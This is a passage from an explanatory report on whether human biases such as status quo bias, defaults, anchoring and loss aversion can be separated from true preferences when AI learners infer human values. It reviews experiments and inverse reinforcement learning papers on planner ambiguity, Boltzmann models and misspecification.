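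Students chose an option more often when it was the status quo. The effect was weaker when they had a strong preference and stronger when there were more alternatives. Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated from their results that if two options were equally popular when neither was the status quo, making one of them the status quo would raise its share to 59 per cent. With four equally popular options, the status quo would get 38.5 per cent and each of the others 20.5 per cent. Goldin and Reck's formula implies that, with a split of 59 to 41, about 82 per cent of people choose consistently and 18 per cent stay with whatever they have.

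The result has held up reasonably well. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication of four of the original questions with about 600 American online participants, reports strong support for the effect in three of them. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found it in Harvard employees' real health insurance decisions, and in how university teachers across the country divided their pension contributions between shares and bonds. Both times, they compared new members with people who had already made a choice.

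The health insurance decisions are more realistic than the questionnaire but harder to interpret, because someone who changes insurer may also have to change doctor. The wording of the inheritance question ruled out drawbacks like this. In the discussions afterwards, students readily accepted that people in general showed the bias, but were a little sceptical that they did themselves. If a learner had asked them whether the status quo had swayed them, they would probably have said no.

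Sticking with a default has at least four competing explanations. Switching can have real drawbacks, as with the doctor. People may have been inattentive. They may read the default as advice. Or loss aversion may make them reluctant to give up what they have. In *The endowment effect, loss aversion, and status quo bias*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) describe a wine-loving economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle that later rose to $200 at auction. He occasionally drank some of it, but would neither sell a bottle at $200 nor pay that much for another.

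A single decision rarely shows which explanation is right. Suppose an employee's health plan covers dental care, which she values at $1,000, while the alternative covers eye care instead. She will switch only if she values the eye care at more than $1,200. Avoiding the paperwork may be worth $200 to her, or she may weigh a lost dollar 1.2 times as heavily as a gained one. An analyst could distinguish these explanations by varying the value of what she gives up. With dental cover worth $3,000 to her, she would demand $3,200 worth of eye care if paperwork were the reason, and $3,600 if it were loss aversion. If she stayed because she had never opened the letter about the alternative, better eye care would not make her switch, but a reminder might. If she stayed because she trusted her employer's judgment, she would stop favoring the default once she learned that a computer had picked it at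 random.

These tests can identify the choice model. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior*, ran tests of this kind in Afghanistan, randomly assigning employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50 per cent matching contribution would have. After further experiments to separate the explanations, they attributed most of the effect to present bias and to the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans. Goldin and Reck think it unlikely that employees in the American pension data treated the default as advice, because those whom the firm had not enrolled automatically didn't move their contributions to the new default of 3 per cent.

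These explanations imply different things about an employee's values. An employee who stays put to avoid real paperwork has made no mistake, but her choice is little evidence of which plan she prefers. One who never opened the letter has expressed no view. One who took the default as advice wanted whatever her employer thought best, and a learner that treats the default as a meaningless frame will miss this. For the loss-averse employee, the dispute between accounts A and C arises again. Inertia may also explain behaviour that looks like loss aversion, a possibility Gal and Rucker raised about mugs.

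### The best default depends on the cause

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, examined which default contribution an employer should set. They modelled several explanations of why defaults work, including the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring, and calculated the best default under each using realistic parameters. The answer depended on the explanation, which choices they counted as relevant to welfare, details of the pension plan, and whether the employer could penalise people for not choosing. They nonetheless found fairly robust reasons for setting the default either at the highest contribution that the employer matches or at zero.

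An invented example shows why the cause matters. A firm has 100 employees. Forty would be best off contributing nothing, 25 contributing 3 per cent of salary and 35 contributing 6 per cent. Each percentage point away from the right amount costs an employee $100. The table shows the total cost to employees, including the cost of switching, under four possible defaults.

| Why employees stay with the default | 0% | 3% | 6% | 12% |
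|---|---|---|---|---|
| switching really costs them $200 | $12,000 | $15,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 |
| switching really costs them $500 | $25,000 | $22,500 | $27,500 | $50,000 |
| they act as if it cost $500, but it costs $20 | $8,200 | $22,500 | $8,300 | $2,000 |
| they never notice the choice | $28,500 | $22,500 | $31,500 | $91,500 |

If switching costs $200, everyone on the wrong contribution switches, so the best default is zero, which more people want than any other contribution. If nobody notices the choice, the best default is the compromise of 3 per cent. If people merely procrastinate, the best default is 12 per cent, which suits nobody. It is far enough from every employee's right amount that they all fill in the form, at a true cost of $20 each.

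Employees make the same choices under every default whether switching really costs them $500 or they only act as if it does. A learner that observed all of those choices still could not determine whether to recommend 3 per cent or 12 per cent. The employer could time employees filling in the form and might find that it takes only $20 worth of effort. But if the employees dread paperwork, someone still has to decide whether the other $480 is a real cost to them or a bias that keeps them from what they want.

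Mistaking why employees keep the default could be expensive. Setting it at 12 per cent saves the procrastinators thousands of dollars, but it costs the employees who never notice it $91,500. And if some employees read the default as advice, they would decide to save 12 per cent of their salary, even though the firm chose that figure because it suited nobody.

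## Anchoring: whether there was a value before the question

In the pension example, every employee had a contribution that was right for her, even if she never opened the letter. Experiments on anchoring raise the possibility that people sometimes have no such number until someone asks for one.

### Bids that follow a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed six products to 55 MIT business students without mentioning a price. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a dollar amount, said whether she would buy each product for that amount, and then bid the most she would pay for it. Either the yes-or-no answer or the bid could lead to a real purchase. The researchers drew the final price at random, so a student's bid affected whether she bought the product but not what she paid, and she had no reason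 to bid low.

| Product | Average bid, lowest fifth of digits | Average bid, highest fifth | Correlation between digits and bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 0.42 |
| cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 0.52 |
| average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 0.33 |
| rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 0.33 |
| design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 0.32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 0.42 |

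The students with the highest digits bid 2.2 to 3.5 times as much as those with the lowest. Yet more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above the trackball and the highly rated wine above the other. Ariely and colleagues call this *coherent arbitrariness*, meaning that people respond sensibly to differences between products, but an irrelevant number helps set the overall level of their valuations.

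They suggest that a buyer starts with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student's range is $5 to $30 for the average wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one, and her digits are 25. Her preferences don't settle whether to pay $25 for the average bottle, but she has to answer, and she happens to say yes. That answer then becomes a precedent, because if the average wine is worth at least $25 to her, the rare one must be worth more. If she remembers her earlier answers and sticks to them, her choices will be consistent even if the first was arbitrary. A learner therefore can't treat consistent bids as evidence that the bidder had values beforehand.

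The researchers also tested something without a shop price. At MIT, 132 people listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream. The researchers then asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would for 50 cents, and showed the rest neither number. Over nine rounds, everyone named the smallest payment they would accept for another 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was 40 cents for people asked about 10 cents, 60 cents for those asked about 50 cents and 44 cents for the rest. All three groups asked for more when the sound was longer, and their averages didn't move closer together over the rounds.

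Trading didn't remove the effect of the anchor either. When students bid against each other in small groups, after seeing either 10 cents or $1, the bids within each group converged, but the 10-cent groups stayed lower than the $1 groups. For 30 seconds of sound, the average bid was 38 cents in the 10-cent groups and $1.32 in the $1 groups. A last experiment used no money. Students chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the sound for various lengths of time. Those who had first considered one minute of sound would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those who had considered three minutes would put up with 162.

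### Smaller effects in later studies

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found much weaker effects in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*. They ran three experiments on buying and selling prices for ordinary goods, each with about 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The correlations between the anchor number and the price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. In a fourth experiment, which used simple gambles, no correlation was higher than 0.08. Students with the highest numbers still tended to ask slightly more for the goods they were selling, so Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but small.

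They had changed some of the goods, moved from a classroom to a laboratory, and used numbers from a computer instead of social security numbers. The last change may matter, because people don't always regard a social security number as meaningless. In an earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson, a third of participants thought it was informative.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The average asking price was about 20 euro cents after the low number and 25 after the high one. The 29 per cent difference was about half the size of the original effect and not statistically significant (p = 0.25). These results cap answers at just over a euro, as the original study capped them at just over a dollar, and the difference disappears without the cap.

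Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that this was not a failed replication. Nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less, so a low number could not reduce them much, and the results were compatible both with no effect and with one much larger than the original. This criticism seems right, and Maniadis and colleagues themselves warned against drawing firm conclusions from one small experiment. A full comparison is impossible because the data from the original sound experiment are lost.

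*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than in the early studies. It found larger effects for anchors that were not random, and no discernible difference when people were paid according to their answers. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of anchoring in general, reports a large overall effect even after allowing for publication bias. It also reports a reduced or null effect when the numbers are random or, unlike the first analysis, when people have financial incentives.

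Random numbers have a smaller effect than non-random ones, such as a price on a label, and this weakens the case for arbitrary values. A random number is the best test because it gives a buyer no information about the product. A buyer may reasonably treat a price on a label as information about quality or about what other shops charge.

### Two values that fit the same bids

Even a reliable and precisely measured anchoring effect would leave the value undetermined. Suppose the woman bids $16 for a keyboard after seeing the number 10. Months later, when she has forgotten her first bid, she sees the number 60 and bids $56. An increase of 50 in the number has raised her bid by $40. If the pull is equally strong everywhere, it is 0.8, and

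bid = 8 + 0.8 × number

To work out what the keyboard is worth to her, we need to know which number would leave her bid undistorted. If a number equal to her true value v has no effect, her bid is v + 0.8 × (number − v), and both bids imply that v is $40. If instead zero has no effect and every other number pushes her bid up, her bid is v + 0.8 × number, and the same two bids imply that v is $8.

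| Number she sees | Her bid | Distortion if the value is $40 | Distortion if the value is $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8 | −$32 | none |
| 10 | $16 | −$24 | +$8 |
| 40 | $40 | none | +$32 |
| 60 | $56 | +$16 | +$48 |

The two rules predict the same bid for every number, so more bids can't help us choose between them. In general, if n is the number that has no effect, the value is 8 + 0.8n. Her bids identify the choice model, including the pull of 0.8, but they don't reveal n, so they don't identify the value. If the shop charges $30, her adviser should buy the keyboard under only one of the two rules.

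A theory of how anchoring works might supply the missing rule. Choplin and Tawney (2010), in *Mathematically Modeling Anchoring Effects*, propose using Anderson's integration model, which treats a judgment as a combination of several inputs. The $40 rule has this form, since it makes her bid a weighted average of her own value and the number. But psychologists disagree about the mechanism. One well-known account is that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports evidence against the current version of that account and recommends discarding it.

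Even if we asked her without mentioning a number, her answer might not be her true value. The sound experiment included a group who saw neither number, and they asked for 44 cents. If we apply the two rules to the averages of the other groups, the pull is about 0.49 under both. The average value is then 69 cents if a number equal to the value has no effect, and 35 cents if zero has no effect, so 44 cents matches neither figure. Treating 44 cents as the true value would be a further assumption, and a doubtful one, because everyone in the experiment had studied a chart of possible prices from 5 cents to a dollar, which might have influenced even this group.

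### A bias that everyone recognises

Hardly anyone would argue that the woman likes paying prices close to numbers she has recently seen. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares this case with two others in which one detail changes what people will pay for chocolates. People will pay less if the chocolates taste disgusting, and nobody calls that a bias. Armstrong expects them to pay less if the seller is rude, too, but he also expects disagreement about whether this is a mistake. Rudeness doesn't change the chocolate, but a customer may have good reason not to reward a rude seller.

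Armstrong's later post, *Anchoring vs taste* (2019), shows how similar a bias and a taste can look to an observer. A person watches a film scene in which someone spins a wheel to suggest a price for a chocolate bar, and it stops at either £0.01 or £100. The person will then pay £1 for the bar after the low number and £3 after the high one. In another version, the scene instead reveals whether the bar contains nuts, and the person will pay £1 if it doesn't and £3 if it does.

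To distinguish them, Armstrong uses a simplified model of a person with two parts. A modeller picks out the relevant facts and sends them to an assessor, which returns a price. The modeller passes on the presence of nuts but not the result of the wheel, which reaches the assessor only because the assessor also receives the film directly. Armstrong then adds a normative assumption that facts the modeller doesn't pass on are irrelevant to the person's reward function. Under this assumption, the wheel causes a bias and the nuts are a matter of taste. He also describes an agent that makes identical purchases but whose modeller passes on the wheel's number and omits the nuts. For that agent, the same assumption classifies the number as a preference and the nuts as a bias. Armstrong accepts this result but wouldn't call the agent human.

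The assumption is attractive because it matches what most people would say about both cases, but it could be wrong for tastes people don't know they have. Someone may enjoy one brand of chocolate more because it contains a little salt, without realizing that the salt is a reason.

We can agree that anchoring is a bias and still not know what the keyboard is worth, since the pull is a mistake under both the $40 rule and the $8 rule. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people can know the bias exists without knowing how large it is, particularly in one person. Suppose a learner observes only the woman's bid of $56 after she sees the number 60, and assumes that a number equal to her value would have no effect. Her value is then $52 if the pull is 0.5, $40 if it is 0.8, and $20 if it is 0.9.

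The average effect of an anchor on other people is a poor substitute for a measurement of its effect on the woman herself. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, found that an anchor influenced the wage demands of people with less education and less work experience significantly more. The learner also can't easily measure the effect on her by asking her repeatedly, because her first answer may affect the later ones.

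Ariely and colleagues tested this with 44 students, three sounds and three numbers. In the first round, one group saw 10 cents and asked for 34 cents on average, while the other saw 90 cents and asked for 73. Both groups then saw 50 cents. In the last round they swapped starting numbers, so the first group saw 90 cents and asked for 45, while the second saw 10 cents and asked for 63. A learner that recorded only the latest number would infer that high anchors reduce prices.

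### Hidden values and constructed ones

Ariely and colleagues write that their students "did not have, or were unable to retrieve" personal values for the products. If the woman has a value for the keyboard but can't retrieve it, her adviser may be right or wrong to pay $30, and other evidence, such as how much she enjoys using it, might show which. But if she had no value for it until someone asked, there was no earlier value against which to judge his decision.

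In *Reference Points as Information*, Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026) formalize the claim that the value exists but is hidden. In their model, people are uncertain how much they value something but can often tell whether it is better or worse than a reference point, and they use that comparison as information about its value. The model generates coherent arbitrariness, so observing it doesn't by itself show that people lack values.

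The psychologist Paul Slovic is closely associated with the other claim. According to the summary of his 1995 account in *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), people build preferences when they need them, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than revealing a complete ranking they already hold. The paper applies his work to unstable ratings by paid annotators.

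Part of the evidence comes from *preference reversals*, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. People often choose one option over another, yet put a higher price on the one they turned down. Suppose the woman chooses a 90 per cent chance of winning $10 over a 10 per cent chance of winning $90, but asks $8 to sell the first bet and $15 to sell the second. A learner trained on her choices will rank the first bet higher, while one trained on her prices will rank the second higher. More data of the same kind will only make each ranking more certain.

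If she already had a ranking and consulted it, the two questions should have produced the same order. A question about dollars may make the $90 prize more prominent, leading her to build her answer around it. But a reversal doesn't prove that she had no ranking, because she may prefer the likely win and set prices badly, or prefer the long shot and choose too cautiously.

People's judgments also depend on whether they see options separately or together. Ariely and colleagues describe a study in which one political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to a district, while another would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately rated the first more highly, and people who saw them side by side preferred the second. In another study, people would pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of the province's polluted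 lakes. People respond much more strongly to quantity when each person values both amounts, which suggests that they work out some of their values only when they can compare options.

In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue that people may not reliably know even whether a familiar activity is pleasant. The title refers to Mark Twain's character, who persuades his friends to pay him for the chance to paint a fence. If the paper is right, a learner could get the sign of a value wrong as well as its size.

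The main reply, proposed by the economist Charles Plott, is that people have stable underlying preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to discover them. On this view, a student's first bid for an unfamiliar keyboard is a poor guess at what it is worth to her, and her bids would settle on that value if she bought keyboards regularly.

Some of the evidence supports him. Fudenberg and colleagues found no anchoring for simple gambles and attribute this to familiarity, although Chapman and Johnson had found a correlation of 0.45 using a more complicated, hypothetical gamble. Experienced workers' greater resistance to anchors and the stable rankings also fit. However, the preference for the keyboard over the trackball is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may reflect only a general belief that keyboards cost more.

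Comparing annoyances provides a better test. In a version of the sound experiment that used social security numbers and higher payments, students with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average to listen to the sound, and those with low numbers asked for $3.55. Afterwards they ranked the sound against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The number had no detectable effect on the ranking. The students seem to have known how annoying the sound was compared with other things, but not what that was worth in dollars.

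The results on repeated experience are less favourable to Plott. Nine rounds with the same sound didn't make the groups' valuations converge, and in the auctions people converged on a price that their group's arbitrary number had helped to set. Bidders may have been copying one another instead of discovering what they wanted. But these sessions lasted about 25 minutes, which is short compared with years of shopping.

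Most plausibly, people often have rankings and rough limits before anyone asks, but not exact prices. The woman would buy the keyboard below $16 and refuse it above $56, whichever number she had seen. An assistant that relied only on choices that neither number reverses, as Bernheim and Rangel propose, could act for her at those prices but would have to ask her about prices between $16 and $56. If Ariely and colleagues are right about precedents, asking "Would you pay $50?" instead of "Would you pay $20?" could raise both the price she gives and her later bids.

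## Assuming or learning a model of the bias

An adviser who knew how strongly numbers pull the woman's bids, and that a number equal to her true value v has no effect, could work out what the keyboard is worth to her from a single bid. With a pull of 0.8,

bid = 0.2v + 0.8 × number

and he can solve for v. The equation is her planner for this task, and running it backwards turns her behaviour into a value.

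The calculation gets less reliable as the bias gets stronger. A $1 error in the recorded bid changes the estimated value by $5 at a pull of 0.8 and by $20 at a pull of 0.95. At a pull of 1, she bids the number she saw, and v disappears from the equation.

### What a known planner can reveal

An employee who always keeps the default is in the same position. Even an observer who knows her rule and watches her under every default her employer could set learns nothing about which pension plan she prefers, because she would keep the default whatever she preferred.

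Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group reward functions by the behaviour that a given planner produces from them, and call this grouping the planner's *ambiguity*. Unlimited observation can reveal which group a person's reward function is in, but can't narrow it down further. This does no harm if every reward function in a group leads to the same advice. For the employee's planner, all reward functions fall into one group, so knowing the planner doesn't help us infer the employee's values.

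Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, assume that anyone who knows a person's planner and policy can deduce her reward function. They admit in a footnote that this isn't guaranteed, and say they set aside only preferences that wouldn't affect what a person does in any conceivable circumstance. But for the employee, those include all her preferences about pensions, even though she might be much better off in one plan than in another.

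Most people do leave a default if the alternative is good enough, and knowing the planner is more useful in those cases. Suppose an observer knows that an employee acts as though a short switching form cost her $200 and a long one $500. If she switches when the form is short and stays when it is long, the alternative must be worth between $200 and $500 more to her than the default. Her choices with forms of intermediate length would narrow the range. This works even if she has status quo bias, as long as the observer knows how large the bias is.

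### Why a biased chooser can reveal more

A bias can even make values easier to infer. A perfectly rational person always picks option A over option B, whether A is worth 1 point more to her or 3 points more. Someone who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 picks A about 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 95 per cent in the second. An observer who knows β can therefore infer how much she prefers A from how often she mistakenly picks B.

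Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, turned this idea into a theorem. They measured how much behaviour reveals by the mutual information between a person's reward function θ and the policy d(θ) that her planner produces:

I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ | d(θ))

H(θ) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward function before seeing the policy, and H(θ | d(θ)) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. They proved that there are families of two-option decisions in which an observer learns nothing from a rational person's policy about which of the possible reward functions she has, but can identify the reward function exactly from a Boltzmann chooser's policy.

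They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless she cared a great deal about speed, in which case she went off the road to overtake. Complete knowledge of the reward function would have scored ln 4, or about 1.39, on their scale. Watching the three-step driver gave 0.70, about half of that, and watching the seven-step driver gave 0.004.

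In another experiment, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions, and simulated people with eight kinds of bias at various strengths. For seven of the eight kinds, there was at least one strength at which a learner with the correct model inferred the reward function better than it could from a rational person. The exception was loss aversion, the only one of this report's four biases that they tested, so their result gives little reason to expect the same benefit for these four.

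They used simulated people because they needed to know the true reward functions. To find out real people's reward functions, an experimenter would need assumptions about which biases affect what people do and say. If those assumptions were wrong, the experiment wouldn't reveal it.

### Inferring values, beliefs and biases together

In practice, the learner doesn't start with a known planner, so Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had their algorithm infer it along with the preferences. They considered two sources of error. A person may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. She may also discount the future hyperbolically, dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience.

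An invented example shows how this kind of discounting separates what she chooses from what she prefers. A doughnut gives a walker 10 points when she arrives at the shop and costs her 6 points one step later. A vegetarian café gives her 4 points on arrival and 6 points a step later, so the café wins by 10 points to 4. Let k be 1. At the start of her walk, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five:

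doughnut: 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3

café: 4/6 + 6/7 ≈ 1.5

She sets out for the café, but her route passes the doughnut shop. At its door, the doughnut scores 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the café, still two steps away, scores about 2.8, so she goes in. A learner that counts only where she eats will infer that she prefers doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues' algorithm compares many combinations of a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, along with whether she foresees her own temptation. It uses Bayes' rule to give more probability to combinations that make her observed route likely. In one case, a walker passes up a slightly nearer branch of a doughnut shop and heads for the café, but stops at a second branch of the same shop on the way. Temptation explains this route better than a steady preference for doughnuts does. Another walker takes a long detour to the café. She may be avoiding temptation,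 or she may have been heading for a noodle shop she didn't know was closed.

They compared the algorithm's conclusions with those of human judges. In the main test, the judges saw a person eat doughnuts twice and go to the café once, by the long route. The algorithm gave a probability of 59 per cent that she preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 judges thought she did. A version of the algorithm that did not model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The agreement between the full algorithm and the judges is encouraging but weak. The judges' figure had a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. In a separate test, people who saw a single walk and knew nothing about the walker's tastes explained it more often by false beliefs or simple preference than by temptation. The algorithm also ranked temptation lower.

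This method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by allowing only a small family of planners, none of which ignores the reward function or tries to minimise it. The method also assumes that a person's preferences are her undiscounted scores and that her impatience is a bias. The human judges seem to have shared that assumption, so their agreement with the algorithm shows that it interprets people much as other people do, not that it interprets them correctly. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority. They didn't model loss aversion, framing or anchoring, and judges probably wouldn't agree as readily about a refused bet.

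### Learning the planner from examples

Writing down a family of planners requires knowing which biases to include. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid this requirement. They trained a neural network, which takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy, to imitate however a simulated person planned.

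They had two ways of avoiding the theorem. In the first, the learner saw 7,000 tasks in which it knew both the person's reward function and her behaviour, and it adjusted the network until the outputs matched that behaviour. It then kept the network fixed and searched, in 1,000 new tasks, for the reward function that would make the network's outputs match what she did. In the second, the learner didn't know any of her reward functions but assumed that she was close to rational. It first trained the network on a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the reward functions together to fit her behaviour. Both methods also assume that she plans in the same way in every task.

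Shah and colleagues tested the two methods on 12 simulated people. One was optimal and five had a bias: two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence about where a move would lead. The other six were versions of these with random errors added. The score is how much reward an optimal planner would earn for the person by using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their published results separately for the two halves of the group gives this table:

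| What the learner did | Six people without random errors | Six people with random errors | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| assumed she was optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| assumed the Boltzmann model | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| learned her planner from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| learned her planner, assuming near-optimality | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

Over all 12, learning from known rewards gained about 10 percentage points over the Boltzmann model, and the near-optimality method gained about 7. But these gains depend on not knowing whether the person makes random errors. A learner that assumed optimal behaviour did as well as either method when there were no random errors, and the Boltzmann model came within one percentage point of the near-optimality method when there were. Only learning from known rewards clearly beat the better of these two simple assumptions, and most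 of its advantage came from the two hyperbolic discounters with random errors, where it scored about 99 per cent.

Using a network also lowered the score. When the demonstrator was optimal, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score from about 87 to 98 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than what their methods gain by learning the bias. That seems too pessimistic, because the exact planner was the correct model of that demonstrator. Over all 12 people, the exact planner averaged only 72 per cent, below both learning methods.

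A further test shows that choosing a learner by how well it predicts behaviour can select one that infers values badly. Shah and colleagues removed the initial training on an optimal agent, so the learner could choose any planner and reward function that fitted the behaviour. Its score fell to 2.6 per cent, which means its reward functions were nearly worthless, but its accuracy in predicting an optimal demonstrator's moves on new maps rose from 64 to 72 per cent. The exact planner scored 98 per cent but predicted only 26 per cent of the moves. Several moves are often equally good, which makes all of these predictions hard.

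### Where known rewards come from

Calibrating a planner on known rewards is the most promising of these methods, but it requires someone to know the rewards, as the programmer does in a simulation. With real people, the nearest equivalent is a task with an assigned goal, such as reaching a particular address or winning a game. We can watch how someone pursues that goal, learn her characteristic mistakes, and correct for them when she pursues her own goals.

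This is reasonable for a mistake about a map but harder to justify for loss aversion. Suppose an experimenter offers the woman a series of bets and tells the learner that her goal is to win as much money as possible. If she refuses bets such as an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, the learner will infer that her planner weighs losses too heavily. If the experimenter instead tells the learner that she also wants to avoid the experience of losing, it will infer from the same refusals that her planner is unbiased. The calibrated model of her bias therefore depends on what the experimenter assumed about her goals.

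He could try to avoid this by having her bet for points that someone else will keep. But she might be less loss-averse when the losses aren't hers, and then the planner he learned would not be the one she uses with her own money. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, and call their assumption of a single planner very strong.

### A learner equipped with prospect theory

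Researchers who know the form of a bias can build it into the learner and estimate only its size. Tung and colleagues did this in their robot simulation in July 2026. One learner assumed expected utility, while the other estimated the parameters of prospect theory along with the reward weights.

The two groups of prospect-theory users had these parameters:

| Users | α, η | λ | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
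| 1992 medians | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| stronger biases | 0.80 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The stronger group shows why the simpler learner had trouble. Tung and colleagues used the weighting curve w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ). A collision in one of a move's 50 simulated futures has a probability of 2 per cent, but at γ = 0.5 the user treats it as about 14 per cent. If the collision makes the outcome a loss, λ then triples its weight. If we ignore curvature, the collision counts about 21 times as much as it would under expected utility, while one with an even chance counts only about 2.6 times as much. A learner that assumes expected utility can make collisions look worse by changing their reward weight, but no single weight fits both cases.

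Tung and colleagues measured regret in scenes the learners hadn't seen and repeated every run with five random seeds. With both groups, the prospect-theory learner's regret kept falling as the number of comparisons grew, while the simpler learner's stayed higher.

What these results say about values depends on how the regret was calculated. Tung and colleagues define it as the value of the move that the true user model chooses, minus the value of the move that the learned model chooses. They don't specify whether "value" includes the user's loss aversion and distorted probabilities. Suppose going forward has an even chance of scoring 3 or −2, and stopping scores 0. The average for going forward is 0.5. With λ = 2.25 and no other distortion, it is

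0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 2 = −0.75

so the user would rather stop. The regret of each move then depends on the scoring:

| Robot's move | Regret scored with the user's loss aversion | Regret scored without it |
|---|---|---|
| stop | 0 | 0 |
| go forward | 0.75 | −0.5 |

In the first column, a robot gets a perfect score by copying the user's choices, loss aversion included. In the second, going forward has negative regret because it is better than what the user would have chosen. In both columns, zero regret means the robot has done as well as the biased user, which isn't the same as doing what is best by her undistorted values.

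The experiment is therefore good evidence that a learner can identify the choice model when it is given the form of the bias, but weaker evidence about values. A more direct test would compare the learned reward weights with the true ones, which Tung and colleagues knew, or let the robot act on the learned weights alone and score the result without the distortions. Even a perfect result could not show that a real person's λ belongs in her planner.

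### How wrong the model can be

Every model of a person's biases will be somewhat wrong, and the consequences can be severe. When Chan and colleagues gave a learner the Boltzmann model and had it observe people with other biases, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one of their small worlds, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. The learner assumes she has seen both and concludes that the larger one can't be worth much more to her.

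An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. A learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually beat one that assumed the Boltzmann model, and so did a learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. This suggests that a rough estimate of λ may be better than none if the person's loss aversion really is a bias.

Assuming unlimited data, Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors are harmless under two standards. The weaker standard requires the learner to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The stronger also requires it to rank all other policies correctly.

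A learner that assumes perfectly optimal choices meets the weaker standard only if the assumption is exactly true. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model meets it for anyone who, in every situation, takes each action sometimes and the best action most often, however her other choices are distributed. It meets the stronger standard only if the person is a Boltzmann chooser, though it can have the wrong β. Two later papers, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), repeat the result about β.

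The difference between the two standards matters when the best option isn't available. Suppose a man picks his favourite lunch 60 per cent of the time, his second favourite 10 per cent and his least favourite 30 per cent, because the least favourite is next to the till. A Boltzmann learner assumes that he picks the lunches he likes more often, so it correctly identifies his favourite but ranks his least favourite second. When his favourite sells out, it orders him his least favourite.

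Steady biases often fail even the weaker standard, because they make the wrong option the most common choice. The woman's refusals are an example if she values every dollar equally. The disease problem is another if we treat each group of students as a single noisy chooser with the same underlying preference. The majority's choice changed with the wording, so the majority must be wrong under one of the wordings. A Boltzmann learner trained only on choices made under that wording will infer the wrong preference.

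Skalse and Abate were more surprised by the effect of giving the learner the wrong discount factor, the proportion of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Suppose a reward function gives someone 99 points for entering a café and takes away 100 when she leaves one step later. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty counts as 99, so the two cancel and don't affect what she does. A learner that assumes 0.99 therefore can't tell whether her reward function includes these rewards. If her real discount factor is 0.9, the penalty counts as only 90, and a brief visit to the café is worth 9 points to her. So the learner can't rule out a reward function that would lead it to give her the wrong advice about cafés.

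They prove that nearly all natural models of behaviour have this weakness, and that it also applies to errors about where actions lead. They expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results, but leave that question open. Over long delays, the assumed factor has to be very close to the true one. If someone with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent between 100 points now and a prize 40 steps away, the prize is worth about 149 points to her. A learner that assumes 0.98 will infer a value of about 224.

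### When small errors stay small

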